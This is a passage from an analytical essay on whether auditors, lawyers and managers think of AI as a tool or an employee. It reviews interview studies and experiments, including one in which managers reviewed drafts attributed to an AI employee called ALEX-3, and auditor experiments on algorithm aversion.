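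Jensen and colleagues asked open questions, such as what came to mind on hearing "AI", whether the person trusted it, and which single word or image would describe it. They did not ask about supervision or controls. Their result suggests that people who know a lot about AI still judge it by comparison with humans. This applies only loosely to auditors, whose expertise is in evidence and controls, but it gives little reason to expect that a machine learning course would stop them from making the same comparison.

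### From "still a tool" to "proto-entity"

People who work in AI have not settled on what to call it, judging by the 57 interviews in *Method, Mind, and Morality*. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans held 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. They spoke to 44 people, 13 of them twice. They found the participants through LinkedIn events on AI. Most were managers, data scientists, researchers and software engineers, but one was a lawyer and one a diplomat. The interviewers asked about each person's work and then about themes that a computer analysis had found in newspaper articles and tweets, so the participants were partly reacting to public debate.

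At one end, a participant dismissed talk of AI coworkers as a "marketing ploy" and said AI was still a tool to him. At the other end, which the researchers call "digital mind", a participant called current systems "an early proto-entity" because they present themselves well as something stable and lasting. In between, people described AI as an assistant, or as an invisible friend who might study alongside a child for 12 years of school. One man had decided to have humanlike conversations only with humans. Another, who worked on emotional AI at a startup, thought customer service chatbots without empathy were garbage.

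A researcher at a leading AI lab said in 2023 that if AI systems have no subjective point of view, you can't put yourself in their shoes. He described them as a cacophony of ten million personalities, probably without any overarching goal. This is an objection to the personality frame because, if he is right, a reviewer who has got to know an AI system's "character" has met one of the many characters it can produce. Developers have since worked on making models more consistent, so his claim should be tested rather than assumed.

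Anthis and colleagues found that participants used frames to cope with four difficulties. The first was the speed of change. A participant who worked in AI policy said in 2023 that he had trouble thinking beyond the weekend. Managers who had learned earlier methods worried that their skills were becoming outdated, which is a problem for anyone who supervises the people building these systems.

Participants also found it difficult to explain AI to other people, and often left most of it out. One told her family that she sold data. A salesperson described a bank whose technical staff had tried to build an all-purpose "God bot". When he typed that his laptop was broken, the bot replied that it didn't understand and gave him a telephone number. A compliance officer who hears about such a system second-hand gets the simplified version, which may then end up in the risk register.

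The remaining two difficulties were assigning responsibility and making trade-offs, such as between accuracy and fairness or between personalization and privacy. Some participants denied that there were any trade-offs, and others left them to somebody else. The participant in AI policy, who is about as close as these interviews come to a regulator, described telling others that they would have to choose between competing goals and that neither choice would be held against them. At least one participant was an exception. He blocked a government project to automate scholarship decisions even though his company had been offered the work.

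Participants also tended to place AI on a single line between tool and coworker. This line combines the machine's autonomy with the human's involvement, which the scheme of tool, servant, assistant and mediator treats separately. An auditor needs to know both. For example, an invoice agent that can queue payments has more autonomy than one that only drafts memos, but a clerk might check every queued payment while no one reads the memos. Anyone who ranks the two agents only by how much they resemble a colleague will miss that the memos get less supervision.

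### Whom people blame when AI is "just a tool"

As the last section described, calling something a tool in law usually implies that the person who uses or makes it is responsible. Interviewees often made the same comparison without indicating who was responsible.

Participants most often blamed the data for harms such as bias. One said that AI itself is never biased and that bad data leads to biased results. Another argued that a computer is only as biased as what people put into it. Both statements treat the system as a passive instrument. They are partly true, but data can't be held responsible, and people chose it and decided that the results were good enough to use. Several developers saw this problem. One insisted that his colleagues could not close their eyes and say "data in, data out". Another first said that no specific group was responsible, then said that only developers who knew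 the data pipeline could remove the bias.

A third view was that AI has so many parts, added by so many people, that nobody understands the whole. The salesperson who told the story about the bank said in 2021 that AI consisted of "bits on bits on bits on bits", and that no one had full accountability. By 2023 he was attributing bias to the data. His interviews show that a person can see AI as a tool without a fixed idea of who is accountable for it, though two interviews with one man don't establish a trend.

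A former member of an AI ethics committee at a large international organization recalled that the committee broke up without agreeing on any standard. He thought AI couldn't be an agent of evil when it was only doing as it was told, and that the person who gave the order was to blame. He said other members were frustrated because they could not make the AI into a moral agent. This is only his account, and he took part in the dispute. The committee could presumably have agreed on who must approve a system and who must stop it without first deciding whether a machine can be evil.

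Another participant pointed out that a perfect tool does whatever its user wants, even when the user is malicious. He wanted a system smart enough to say "No, I'm not doing that." In an accounts department, such an agent would refuse to queue an invoice when a dishonest manager told it to. The refusal would be a useful extra barrier but a poor replacement for a rule in the payment software that blocks the transaction, because the manager could try rewording the request.

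*Method, Mind, and Morality* does not measure whether any of these frames changed a decision, or claim to show cause and effect. One author interpreted and coded all the interviews. The participants were also talking about AI and society in general, where responsibility is hard to assign. A controller who signs off on a particular set of accounts has far less room to be vague about who is responsible.

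### Audit partners on tools that need experience

Audit firms have given researchers more access than most employers of compliance staff have, but the interviews are mainly about how AI will affect auditors.

The oldest of these studies predates current language models. In *Collective professional role identity in the age of artificial intelligence*, Goto (2021) analyzed a decade of publications by Japan's professional association of auditors and interviewed 42 auditors from the association and the "Big Four" firms in 2017 and 2018. The interviewees from the firms were not typical auditors, because they were leading their employers' efforts to adopt AI. Auditors were trying to work out what would be left for them to do. Goto found six roles they imagined for themselves, including "Productivity Maximiser", "Data-empowered Advisor" and "Guardian of Capitalism as before". They imagined AI taking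 over routine work, which would free them to use their expertise.

Goto concludes that these themes reinforced one another and put the profession's future in a positive light. This is a reason for caution about what auditors say AI is, because they sell human judgment and, like AI vendors, have an interest in how AI is described. The description "AI is a tool that supports the auditor" may be accurate, but it also implies that auditors will keep their jobs.

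*How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* (Law and Shen, 2024) reports interviews with 11 experienced US audit partners who used AI in their audits. None said that AI had replaced or would replace human auditors, and several said headcount had grown along with their business. The partners said firms usually decide on AI investments nationally, while local offices decide whether to use the tools. They agreed that AI had improved audit quality and said it had not lowered fees.

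These answers about adoption and jobs fit almost any mental model of AI. A partner who thinks of AI as a calculator and one who thinks of it as a keen but inexperienced trainee could both say that it won't replace auditors, yet they might review its work quite differently. Law and Shen support the partners' statements about jobs with résumé data from 648 audit offices between 2011 and 2019. They found that offices that hired AI staff had 4.3% more auditor jobs than offices that hadn't yet done so. There is no similar check on what the partners think AI is.

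For *AI Use in Auditing* (2025), the Australian researchers Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed seven audit partners, four auditors and audit managers, two technology specialists and a senior manager at a professional organization. Most of the interviewees worked for Big Four firms. The researchers asked about four worries: that auditors would lose skills, defer to the software, stop monitoring it, or overestimate their own competence because the software made the work easy.

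The interviewees nearly always called AI a tool. One partner said that current systems map out the complete view so that auditors can understand it, "rather than letting the tool make decisions". But the way the firms arranged the work sometimes resembled the supervision of junior staff. One firm, whose AI platform already had more than 10,000 users in 14 countries, wanted AI to do a first pass over large volumes of documents, for example when testing operating expenses, and forward the results to an auditor for review. This shows that "tool" in an interview can describe a system that does work a trainee might otherwise do. It doesn't prove that the partners think of AI as an employee, because a review step is a sensible control for software as well.

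One partner went further and talked about the AI and the auditors somewhat as if they were trainees competing for the same assignments. The partner said that if firms automate only a small part of the audit with limited data, the tool won't have enough experience to work efficiently and "be professionally skeptical", but if they give it work that needs a lot of judgment, the auditors will lose experience.

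The second half of that worry is justified. Auditors who never do the basic work may be unable to review it later, and several interviewees feared that early-career auditors would lose interest in mundane tasks. The first half treats AI too much like an employee, since an AI tool, unlike a trainee, may learn nothing from the invoices it processes. Besides experience with many cases, professional skepticism requires an auditor to question plausible explanations. A firm can test whether an AI tool does this by giving it misleading explanations along with planted errors.

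Another partner noticed a gap in the view of AI as a tool. The partner said that auditing standards treat the computer as a record of the transaction, but an AI tool can make the transaction happen. An auditor testing whether the record is accurate would then be examining the output of the system that caused the transaction. This is the same weakness as in the invoice agent's messages and payment queue, and it is encouraging that a working auditor found it without prompting from theory.

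The interviewees said they limited the tools to narrow tasks such as mapping and calculation, and trained auditors to use them. A senior audit manager said the firm turned down tools that were "huge black boxes" because they wouldn't meet documentation standards and clients wouldn't accept them. Firms generally made the tools optional, but managers who chose not to use one had to explain why. A partner responsible for technology said that neither humans nor AI would ever be 100% accurate, so the process needed a check either way. This is a good principle, and it doesn't depend on any of the four comparisons.

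The interviews can't establish whether the checks work. The interviewees tended to think that the risk of deferring to the software was small because the tools did mostly simple tasks. Seethamraju and Hecimovic concede that this may look optimistic and call for evidence from other people, including the audited companies. Experiments that measure how far auditors actually rely on AI are a better guide.

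### Lawyers and the comparison with ordinary software

Of the interview studies, *I Always Felt that Something Was Wrong* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has the widest spread of relevant jobs. The researchers interviewed 24 professionals in Chinese about the compliance risks of using language models. The group included two lawyers, two court clerks, an auditor, an IT auditor, a tax adviser, an accounting manager and two public servants. Among the others were a surgeon, a journalist and a livestreamer. The researchers recruited participants by word of mouth and gave them all a short introduction to language models before the interviews.

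A second paper, *Towards Human-Centered RegTech* (Hu, Yao and Lu, 2025), appears to describe the same interviews. It also reports on 24 professionals, 12 men and 12 women from eight industries, and gives July to September 2024 as the recruitment period. Some details differ. Participant 12 is a user experience designer in the first paper and a management consultant in the second, and the first paper lists no management consultants. It is safest to treat the two papers as evidence from the same 24 people.

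When asked about risk, several participants compared language models with software they already used. One lawyer said her colleagues record conversations with clients and use AI software to transcribe and summarize them. GPT served the same purpose, she said, "so it is fine". A university lecturer asked whether most academic papers would have to be retracted if the grammar checker Grammarly broke the rules. A content creator asked how a language model differed from a cloud disk. Hu and colleagues think people like these underestimated the risks because they were comfortable with familiar software.

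That seems right, and comparing AI to a hammer or a calculator tends to hide this weakness in thinking of AI as a tool. People who call AI a tool have a particular tool in mind, and they assume AI shares its safety record. The lawyer's comparison describes the task fairly, but it leaves open whether the provider keeps the recording, who can read it, and whether it will be used to train a later model. The same questions apply to the transcription software, so the comparison may give her reason to worry about both.

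A financial analyst in the group explained more precisely where the comparison fails. Her firm's rules forbid storing data on a certain cloud drive and uploading meeting records from unapproved accounts. She can follow those rules because uploading is a separate act, with a button she knows not to click. With GPT, she said, you are just having a conversation, and it is hard to know how to control the process. Data can leave the firm with any message, so a firm that wants the same protection has to limit which systems staff can access or scan what they type.

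The IT auditor had a similar difficulty as a reviewer. She could test who had access to a system, how it was changed and how it was physically secured, as auditors do for other business software. But she found the established procedure hard to follow when a client's employees used ChatGPT for their work, because it was neither official software nor an in-house system. The company auditor said her handbook had no method for auditing such data and her training had covered basic use but not the principles. Both auditors started with the tool frame because their procedures are based on it, and both could say where it stopped being useful.

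To protect themselves, 14 of the 24 people preferred to disguise the information they typed in, for example by using false names or mixing fictional details with real ones. Five limited how much detail they gave. One of the court clerks read the provider's customer agreement to see who could view the data. An actuary refused to use any software that the company or the client hadn't approved. Participants in the second paper also described a "zero-trust" approach in which they treated every output as an unverified draft. One analyst complained that this only added to the "auditing" workload.

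Most of these checks control what goes into the system, which makes sense for people whose main fear is a leak. But they can make the output worse, because a model given a contract with the parties disguised and the key figures removed has less information to work with. The checks are also private habits. One of the lawyers said that without detailed guidelines, she was free to decide how to use the software for her work, and that it came down to character. An auditor couldn't treat such a habit as a control, since nobody else can see whether she follows it.

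Comparisons of AI to an employee were rarer in this group. The other lawyer compared GPT with members of his own profession to warn that it is no substitute for a real lawyer, and that anyone who passed on its mistakes would face questions from clients and ridicule from peers. This comparison still leads to a useful control, because it keeps the lawyer's name and reputation attached to the advice.

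American public defenders seem to be at least as doubtful. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites interviews by Cheong and colleagues in which 85% of the defenders doubted that AI could reliably verify research output. They mentioned invented material, poor handling of legal context and incomplete answers. In a test by New Jersey's public defender office, experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google application that answers from documents the user supplies. Although it had relevant briefs to work from, 66% of its answers had problems.

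The test is a good use of the tool frame. Its result applies to one product at one time, and newer models may well do better. The defenders' method will still be useful when the figure is out of date, because the office can put the same queries to the next system and compare the results.

Compliance experts who assess AI systems professionally have said even less about what they think AI is. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), researchers interviewed six of them about the documents they consult, or would expect assessors to consult, when checking whether a system complies with AI regulation such as the EU's AI Act. The experts agreed that there was no universal standard for these documents yet. Some said the main evidence could be a single technical document, which the firm might compile from business records and interviews, though assessors might ask for more during the assessment.

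An assessor who works mainly from a technical document treats the AI system much like a manufactured product, whatever their own beliefs about AI. In compliance work, how a system is framed may therefore depend more on the paperwork than on the assessor's views. For example, an assessor who privately thinks of the system as an employee has nowhere to record what it may do without permission if the form has no heading for it.

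### When what people say differs from what they do

Interviews record only what people are willing to tell a researcher. Hu and colleagues warn that their participants may have misremembered or given answers that made them look good, and they suggest checking logs of what people typed. The risk is considerable when the subject is compliance, because few professionals will admit to an interviewer that they paste client files into a chatbot and sign the output without checking it.

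The lawyer who thought GPT was fine for summarizing client conversations, for example, said in the same interview that leaking customer information was "tantamount to professional suicide". She may have had good reasons to think her software was safe. But her remark about leaks sounds like it came from someone who would refuse to upload a recording, so a researcher who had asked only about her attitude to confidentiality would have predicted her conduct badly.

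People can also be mistaken about their own frames. Cheng and colleagues point to earlier research in which people treated computers as social actors without realizing that they saw them as human-like. That is one reason they asked for metaphors instead of asking directly how human AI seems. An auditor could sincerely answer "it's a tool" and still be reluctant to reject its politely worded memo. Someone else may say that the agent "thinks" the invoice is a duplicate because that is shorter than describing the matching rule, and then check the agent's work exactly as they would check a spreadsheet.

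*Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) compared the instructions participants wrote for long projects when the recipient was an AI system and when it was a human colleague. Participants gave AI rigid, prescriptive instructions but wrote open-ended ones for colleagues that left them room to decide. Yet in interviews the same people said their ideal AI collaborator would combine human-like partnership with the efficiency of a tool.

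The participants wrote their instructions as if for a machine, even though they may have wanted a colleague. Detailed instructions help with controls because they give a reviewer something to test the output against. But they cover only what the writer thought of, and an agent that meets an unfamiliar invoice layout needs to know what the instructions are for. The study is about handing over work, so it doesn't show whether people who write strict instructions also check the results strictly.

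Most of this evidence is also dated. Data collection ended in August 2024 for the metaphors and in 2023 for the interviews with AI professionals. Most people in these studies were thinking of chatbots, search engines and software for narrow tasks, and few would have had an AI agent working in their department for months. During Cheng and colleagues' study, the public was already comparing AI less to computers and search engines and more to assistants. Professionals may have made the same shift since then, or their experience with agents may have led them back to calling AI a "tool".

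Even if a new survey asked the four professions directly and 60% of auditors said AI was like an employee, it would not show whether they would give it fewer permissions, check its work less, or blame it more when it failed. To find out, researchers have to change the comparison while keeping the system the same and then watch what people do, as one experiment did with 1,261 managers in human resources and finance.

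## An experiment on calling AI an employee or a tool

Wiles and colleagues gave managers identical documents and varied only who was said to have drafted them. Emma Wiles teaches at Boston University, and her co-authors Megan Hsu, Julie Bedard and Matthew Kropp work at the research institute of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The managers worked in finance and human resources and were not auditors, lawyers or regulators, but many of them operate the kind of control that auditors test, in which someone reads a document, corrects it and signs it.

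### Firms that already list AI on a chart

The study began with a survey in January 2026. A research firm recruited 1,261 managers, directors and executives from its network of experts, 53% of them in finance and 47% in human resources. All worked in the private sector and reviewed documents such as budgets or job descriptions at least once a quarter.

Of these managers, 31% said their organization's leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said AI agents appear on an organizational or workflow chart. These are shares of managers, not of firms. Among the managers who reported AI on a chart, 31% worked for companies with more than 10,000 staff, compared with 17% of the other managers.

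Organizations often present AI as both a tool and an employee. Among managers whose organizations put AI agents on the organization chart, 51% said their organization presents AI as a teammate and 76% said it presents AI as a tool, so at least a quarter reported both. An auditor who asks one of those managers how the firm regards its AI could get either answer.

### Identical documents, three stories

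About a week later, 857 of the managers came back for the experiment. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Finance managers got budget documents and human resources managers got job descriptions. Before starting, each manager read one of three randomly assigned stories.

In the tool story, the manager had used an AI tool to draft the documents. In the AI-employee story, the drafter was ALEX-3, an AI employee that had reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the department's organizational chart. The human-employee story replaced ALEX-3 with Alex, a person with the same time on the team, reporting line and place on the chart.

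The results can't isolate the effect of the word "employee", because the two AI stories differ in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had only recently started using the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for half a year, and people may check a familiar system less closely whatever it is called. The tool story also described the manager as producing the drafts. The experiment therefore tests name, history and reporting line together, which is roughly the combination a firm adopts when it puts an agent on its org chart.

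The researchers scored each review with F1, a measure that combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of the planted errors that the manager flagged, and precision is the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors. F1 is twice the product of recall and precision, divided by their sum.

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 10 passages, 7 of which are real errors. Precision is 7/10, or 0.70, and recall is 7/20, or 0.35. F1 is (2 × 0.70 × 0.35) / (0.70 + 0.35), or about 0.47. A manager who flags 100 passages and catches all 20 errors has perfect recall, but precision is only 0.20 and F1 falls to 0.33, so managers can't score well just by flagging everything.

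The managers also decided whether to ask for another reviewer. When asking carried no penalty, 98% of the tool group asked, which shows only that people want a second opinion under those conditions. The researchers then repeated the question with reward tickets at stake. Managers who asked gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Those who didn't ask kept the tickets they had. Only managers who had reviewed badly gained by asking, so the question tested whether they knew they had done badly.

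Finally, each manager divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents, mainly among themselves, their team, the organization's leaders and the AI system.

### No average effect, but a large one in some firms

After excluding 44 people who failed an attention check, Wiles and colleagues analyzed 813 managers, of whom 713 had submitted reviewed documents and so had an error score. Across the whole sample, the AI-employee story had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. F1 averaged 0.48 in the tool group, and the estimated effect of the AI-employee story was -0.003 (90% interval about -0.03 to 0.03). A large average effect is therefore unlikely. However, about a quarter of the tool group could not correctly say afterwards who had drafted the documents, which would weaken any effect of the story.

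The researchers then divided the managers by whether they had reported AI agents on a chart in the earlier survey.

| Outcome | Tool story, AI on chart | Change with AI-employee story, all managers | Change, no AI on chart | Change, AI on chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | −0.003 | +0.015 | −0.069 |
| Requests for review at a price | 50% | +2 points | −3 points | +22 points |
| Responsibility: the manager | 51 points | −1 point | +1 point | −9 points |
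| Responsibility: the AI system | 19 points | +3 points | +2 points | +8 points |

In firms with AI on an organizational chart, managers flagged about 37 of every 100 planted errors when they read that a tool had produced the drafts, and about 30 when they read that ALEX-3, an AI employee, had. Precision, the share of flags that marked real errors, also fell from 0.70 to about 0.62, so the managers were not simply flagging more selectively. F1, which combines both measures, fell by 16%. Their confidence in signing off did not change detectably. In the survey, 66% of managers in these firms had said that they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% of other managers.

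The story about the human Alex did not have the same effect, so managers don't seem to relax whenever a subordinate does the drafting. In firms with AI on an org chart, F1 was about 0.05 higher with the human-employee story than with the tool story, requests for review were 14 points lower, and managers took 6 points more responsibility. The main analysis does not rely on these separate estimates, so they are better evidence that the ALEX-3 pattern was absent than that a human name makes reviewers more careful.

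Supporters of calling AI an employee hope it will lead managers to supervise the AI as they would a new clerk. Managers in these firms seem to have given ALEX-3 the responsibility of an employee without supervising it like one.

### How much the subgroup result can support

Researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will eventually find a group with a striking result, so it matters whether they chose the division in advance. Before the experiment began, Bedard (2026) registered the three stories, the planned sample and five families of outcomes in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*. The public entry does not mention dividing managers by their firms' charts or list responsibility as an outcome, but a fuller analysis plan is not public. In November 2026, Ragnar Heil, a blogger who builds AI agents, summarized the newest version of the paper by Wiles and colleagues and wrote that the division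 by chart was not the primary one they had registered.

That makes the subgroup result exploratory. But the story can't have influenced who was in the subgroup, because the managers answered the question about charts a week before they read any story.

The subgroup is also small. Wiles and colleagues don't report its size, but if the survey's 23% holds for the 813 managers, it has about 190 people, a little over 60 per story. The averages they report are consistent with that share.

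The estimates are imprecise because the groups are small. The claim that charts matter depends on the difference between the story's effect in firms with AI on a chart and its effect in other firms. For F1 this difference is 0.084, with a 90% interval of about 0.02 to 0.15, calculated from the reported standard error. It is 25 points for requests for review (11 to 39) and 10 points for the manager's own responsibility (about 1 to 18). The more usual 95% interval would include zero for the manager's responsibility and for the AI system's share. The evidence is therefore strongest for the extra requests and weakest for the shift in responsibility, the finding most people repeat.

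Firms also weren't assigned at random to list AI agents on their charts. Those that do are larger and more often in technology or finance, and their managers in the sample were more junior. Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily use of AI, the technology industry or firm size could produce the same pattern, and none reproduced all of it. In smaller firms, the ALEX-3 story also moved about 6 points of responsibility away from managers and about as many toward the AI, while there was no such shift in larger firms. Size can't explain the result for charts, because firms with charts tend to be large. But the difference by size makes this check less reassuring, because it is a second difference that the theory didn't predict and shows how easily such differences turn up.

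The researchers' explanation is that a chart makes the idea of an AI employee credible. In a firm without one, "ALEX-3, your direct report" is just a line in a survey. *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) reports another possible reason from Wiles: managers tend to assume that their organization would not have assigned them a bad AI employee. This assumption was wrong in the experiment, because the documents were the same in every group. At work it may sometimes be reasonable, since a firm may have tested an agent before giving it a formal role, but the reviewer would still need to know what the test covered.

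The result is plausible enough to act on where the precaution takes little effort. A firm with AI agents on its organization chart could plant errors in a few real memos, vary how it describes the drafter and see what its reviewers catch. The original experiment is weaker evidence about outside auditors, who review other people's controls and may face sanctions from a regulator. It included no regulators, because the researchers excluded the public sector.

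### When asking for another reviewer is the right choice

*Harvard Business Review*'s summary of the researchers' article about the study, which bubbles.town reproduces, lists "increased unnecessary escalation" among the harms of treating AI as an employee, but the paper's own data suggest the opposite.

Wiles and colleagues counted a decision as well judged if a manager asked for review after catching fewer than half the errors, or didn't ask after catching more. In firms with AI on a chart, the ALEX-3 story raised the share of well-judged decisions by about 17 percentage points. This is unsurprising, because the average manager caught far fewer than half the errors and so had good reason to ask. But part of the improvement doesn't reflect better judgment, since managers who review less carefully need more help.

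Whether the extra requests make up for the weaker first review depends on the second reviewer. Suppose there are 100 errors, and a second reviewer catches 37% of those the first one missed. With the tool story, the first reviewer catches 37, and half the reviews go to a second person, who catches about 12 more, for a total of 49. With the ALEX-3 story, the first reviewer catches 30, and 72% of reviews go to a second person, who catches about 19 more. The total is again 49, so on these assumptions the firm uses more of its employees' time to catch the same number of errors.

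The study ended before any second review, so those assumptions are untested. A second reviewer who hears that ALEX-3's manager has already checked the document may also check it less carefully. If that person catches only 30% of the remaining errors, the total drops to 45.

In the newest version of the paper, Wiles and colleagues suggest a less flattering motive for the requests. Heil reports that they compare the requests to passing a hot potato, because a request creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone and may reduce the manager's share of the blame. A manager with that motive can still be right to ask. But the second review, like the manager's signature on an invoice, is a real check only if whoever gives it redoes some of the work.

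The drafter's label also matters less than how many errors all three groups missed. Even when the drafter was described as a tool, managers across the whole sample missed about 59% of the planted errors. They had only twenty minutes for five documents, and a controller working on real accounts may have longer. But a company that relies on a manager's signature to catch mistakes should be more concerned about that miss rate than about what to call the agent.

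### How the subgroup dropped out of the story

Many accounts of the study present the subgroup result as true of managers in general, including some from the researchers' own institute. In one of the institute's accounts, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues write that humanizing AI can shift accountability, increase escalation and reduce review quality, without mentioning that these effects appeared only in firms with AI on an organizational chart. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary of the *Harvard Business Review* article, states that managers identified 18% fewer errors. O’Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, repeats the 18% figure and applies the 44% rise in requests for review to participants in general.

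The 44% is a 22-point rise from a base of 50%. The 18% is harder to trace. The 16% in the March 2026 version is the fall in F1, which also counts false alarms. A statement about "fewer errors" should refer to recall, which fell by 0.071 from 0.37, or about 19%. The July version, as Dunham reported it, kept the 16%, and Heil gives 17% for the newest version. The 18% may therefore be a recall figure from a slightly different analysis, but BCG's summary doesn't explain it. The gap between 16% and 18% matters much less than the missing condition, since the effect for all managers was close to zero.

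The consulting firm Korn Ferry writes in *The New Excuse* that "the same managers" were much more diligent when overseeing humans, but each manager read only one story, so no manager reviewed both kinds of work.

Rogelberg's *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026) reports that people assigned an AI employee were 7% more concerned about being replaced and had 10% less trust in how their workplace would use AI. But in the experiment, calling the AI an employee had no detectable effect on worry about job security. The survey found more worry and less trust among managers whose leaders present AI as a teammate, though this is a correlation, and those firms may also be automating more jobs. BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) describes a similar finding more carefully, linking uncertainty about professional identity to how leaders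 present AI.

Dunham and Krass both limited the finding to the subgroup, and Krass also reported, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, that the differences across all managers were not significant. A compliance officer who read only the other accounts might ban the word "employee" in a firm where the ban would not improve the quality of reviews.

### Responsibility that nobody can enforce

Wiles and colleagues call the gap between perceived and enforceable accountability an "accountability wedge". One manager told them that when the AI makes a mistake, the fault lies with the technology, not the human, but nobody will penalize the AI or withhold its bonus. Krass quotes another manager, whose organization has an agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong, people there ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

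That question can be useful if it leads someone to Kevin's instructions, data access or tests, but it does harm if it ends the inquiry. The researchers connect this to an older distinction in economics between formal authority, which is the right to approve, and real authority, which is the control that comes from having the information. A manager who signs a budget ALEX-3 drafted without checking it keeps the formal authority but has let ALEX-3 make the decision.

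Other surveys also find confusion about who is responsible when AI fails. Bramwell (2026), in *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?*, reports on a Wharton study in which managers said it was unclear who should be held responsible. Gaetano (2026), in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, found different studies pointing to the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board.

Wiles and colleagues propose giving every agent an explicitly accountable human owner, setting minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes decisions, and making sure that requests for another review don't replace careful checking. These suggestions are sensible, but the experiment didn't test them, and its results give some reason to doubt that naming an owner is enough. The managers who read about ALEX-3 knew that it reported to them and that they were reviewing its drafts, but those in firms with AI on the org chart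 still shifted responsibility toward the system.

SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) raises a different objection. Its title is the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who take the blame when an automated system fails. A named owner may be an employee who did not design the agent, cannot fully inspect it and had little power to stop it. Punishing that person would formally close the accountability wedge without making the next failure less likely.

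*Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) appears to give the opposite advice. It recommends treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries, explicit accountability and regular evaluation. The experiment doesn't refute this, because all three groups reviewed the same drafts under the same conditions, with no variation in the agent's permissions or how often it was tested. A firm can adopt Fuller's controls without giving the agent a human name or a place on the org chart. Kropp told Rogelberg that he wasn't advising firms against doing either, but that they should expect and manage the change in people's behavior.

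A suitable owner for the invoice agent would be someone who can see its logs, narrow its permissions and suspend its access to the payment queue, and who has time to redo a sample of its matches. A clerk who receives only the finished memos has none of these powers, so naming that clerk as the owner would mainly give the firm someone to blame.

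## Experiments on how auditors and legislators respond to AI

In experiments that began several years before the ALEX-3 experiment, auditors gave AI evidence too little weight, which helped the clients whose figures they were supposed to challenge. This looks like the opposite of the problem in the ALEX-3 experiment.

### The same evidence from a person and from a machine

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice from a computer more heavily than identical advice from a person. Psychologists have found it in forecasts of stock prices and students' grades, and in recommendations of jokes, where people were reluctant to use a system that did better than human recommenders. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, tested whether auditors share it.

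An earlier draft, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 170 Big Four audit seniors with about four years' experience. Each played the auditor in charge at a fictional bank and had to judge its allowance for loan losses, the amount it sets aside for loans that borrowers may not repay. The audit firm's evidence suggested that the allowance was too small and that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million.

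Some auditors read that the audit firm's evidence came from its valuation specialists, and the others read that it came from a proprietary AI called the Amadeus System. The reports were otherwise identical, and in both versions the firm approved of the source. The experiment also varied whether the bank had valued the property behind its loans by applying market data uniformly or by relying on its loan officers' judgment. Each auditor then proposed an adjustment to the bank's figures, and a larger adjustment meant more reliance on the audit firm's evidence.

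When the bank had used the uniform method, auditors with evidence from human specialists proposed an average adjustment of $19.8 million, while those with evidence from the AI proposed $11.2 million, or 43% less. When the bank had relied on its loan officers, the averages were $22.1 million and $19.9 million, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Whether the auditors discounted the AI therefore depended on the client's method. They discounted it when the client had used the uniform method, which looks tidy but which a client can bias by choosing the price indices that go into it.

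The evidence that the gap depends on the client's method is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. The researchers excluded 29 people who could not correctly say where the firm's evidence came from or how the bank had made its estimate, and the difference between the two situations is not statistically significant when those people are included.

The finding also predates the release of ChatGPT by several months, as the article appeared in March 2022. Only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, so nearly all of them were reacting to a kind of system they knew only by description. An auditor who has used AI every week for two years has some experience of when it fails, and may discount it less, or more selectively.

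It is hard to say whether these auditors had a low opinion of AI. They rated the bank's evidence more highly when its method was uniform, whichever source the audit firm had used, but the higher rating led to smaller adjustments only when the opposing evidence came from the AI. They may have thought the AI less competent, or found it easier to overrule a machine than colleagues in the valuation group, who could object. Both groups agreed that their firm considered the source credible, but that question did not measure the auditors' own views.

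### When auditors know more about the system

Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, tested whether a fuller explanation would help. They gave 98 audit managers, who averaged about seven years' experience, the case of an insurer that might have set aside $28 million too little for claims. The insurer and the audit firm's specialist disagreed about how much people would travel after the pandemic, which mattered because more travel means more car accidents. The insurer expected travel to stay 16% below its pre-pandemic level, and the specialist expected it to stay 10% below.

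Again, the specialist was either a human team or an AI system. Some managers received a memo that briefly outlined the specialist's method, while others received the same memo with an extra section on the factors behind the travel forecast. The table shows the average adjustments in both experiments.

| Situation | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Bank relied on loan officers' judgment | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |
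| Bank applied market data uniformly | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Insurer, brief memo | $19.2 million | $12.8 million |
| Insurer, detailed memo | $15.7 million | $16.7 million |

Managers discounted the AI much as the audit seniors had when the memo was brief, but treated it and the human specialists about the same when the memo was detailed. The averages suggest that detail made managers trust the AI more and the human specialists less, but with only about 25 people in each group, neither change is statistically reliable on its own.

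The managers seem to have had no firm belief about AI. Those with little other information used the source as a clue to the quality of the evidence, while those who were given reasons seem to have assessed the reasons. In *On Humans and AI*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues (2026) found something similar when people faced a dilemma in financial reporting. Participants followed a model's advice if it came with an explanation, but tended to discount advice without one and sometimes reacted against it.

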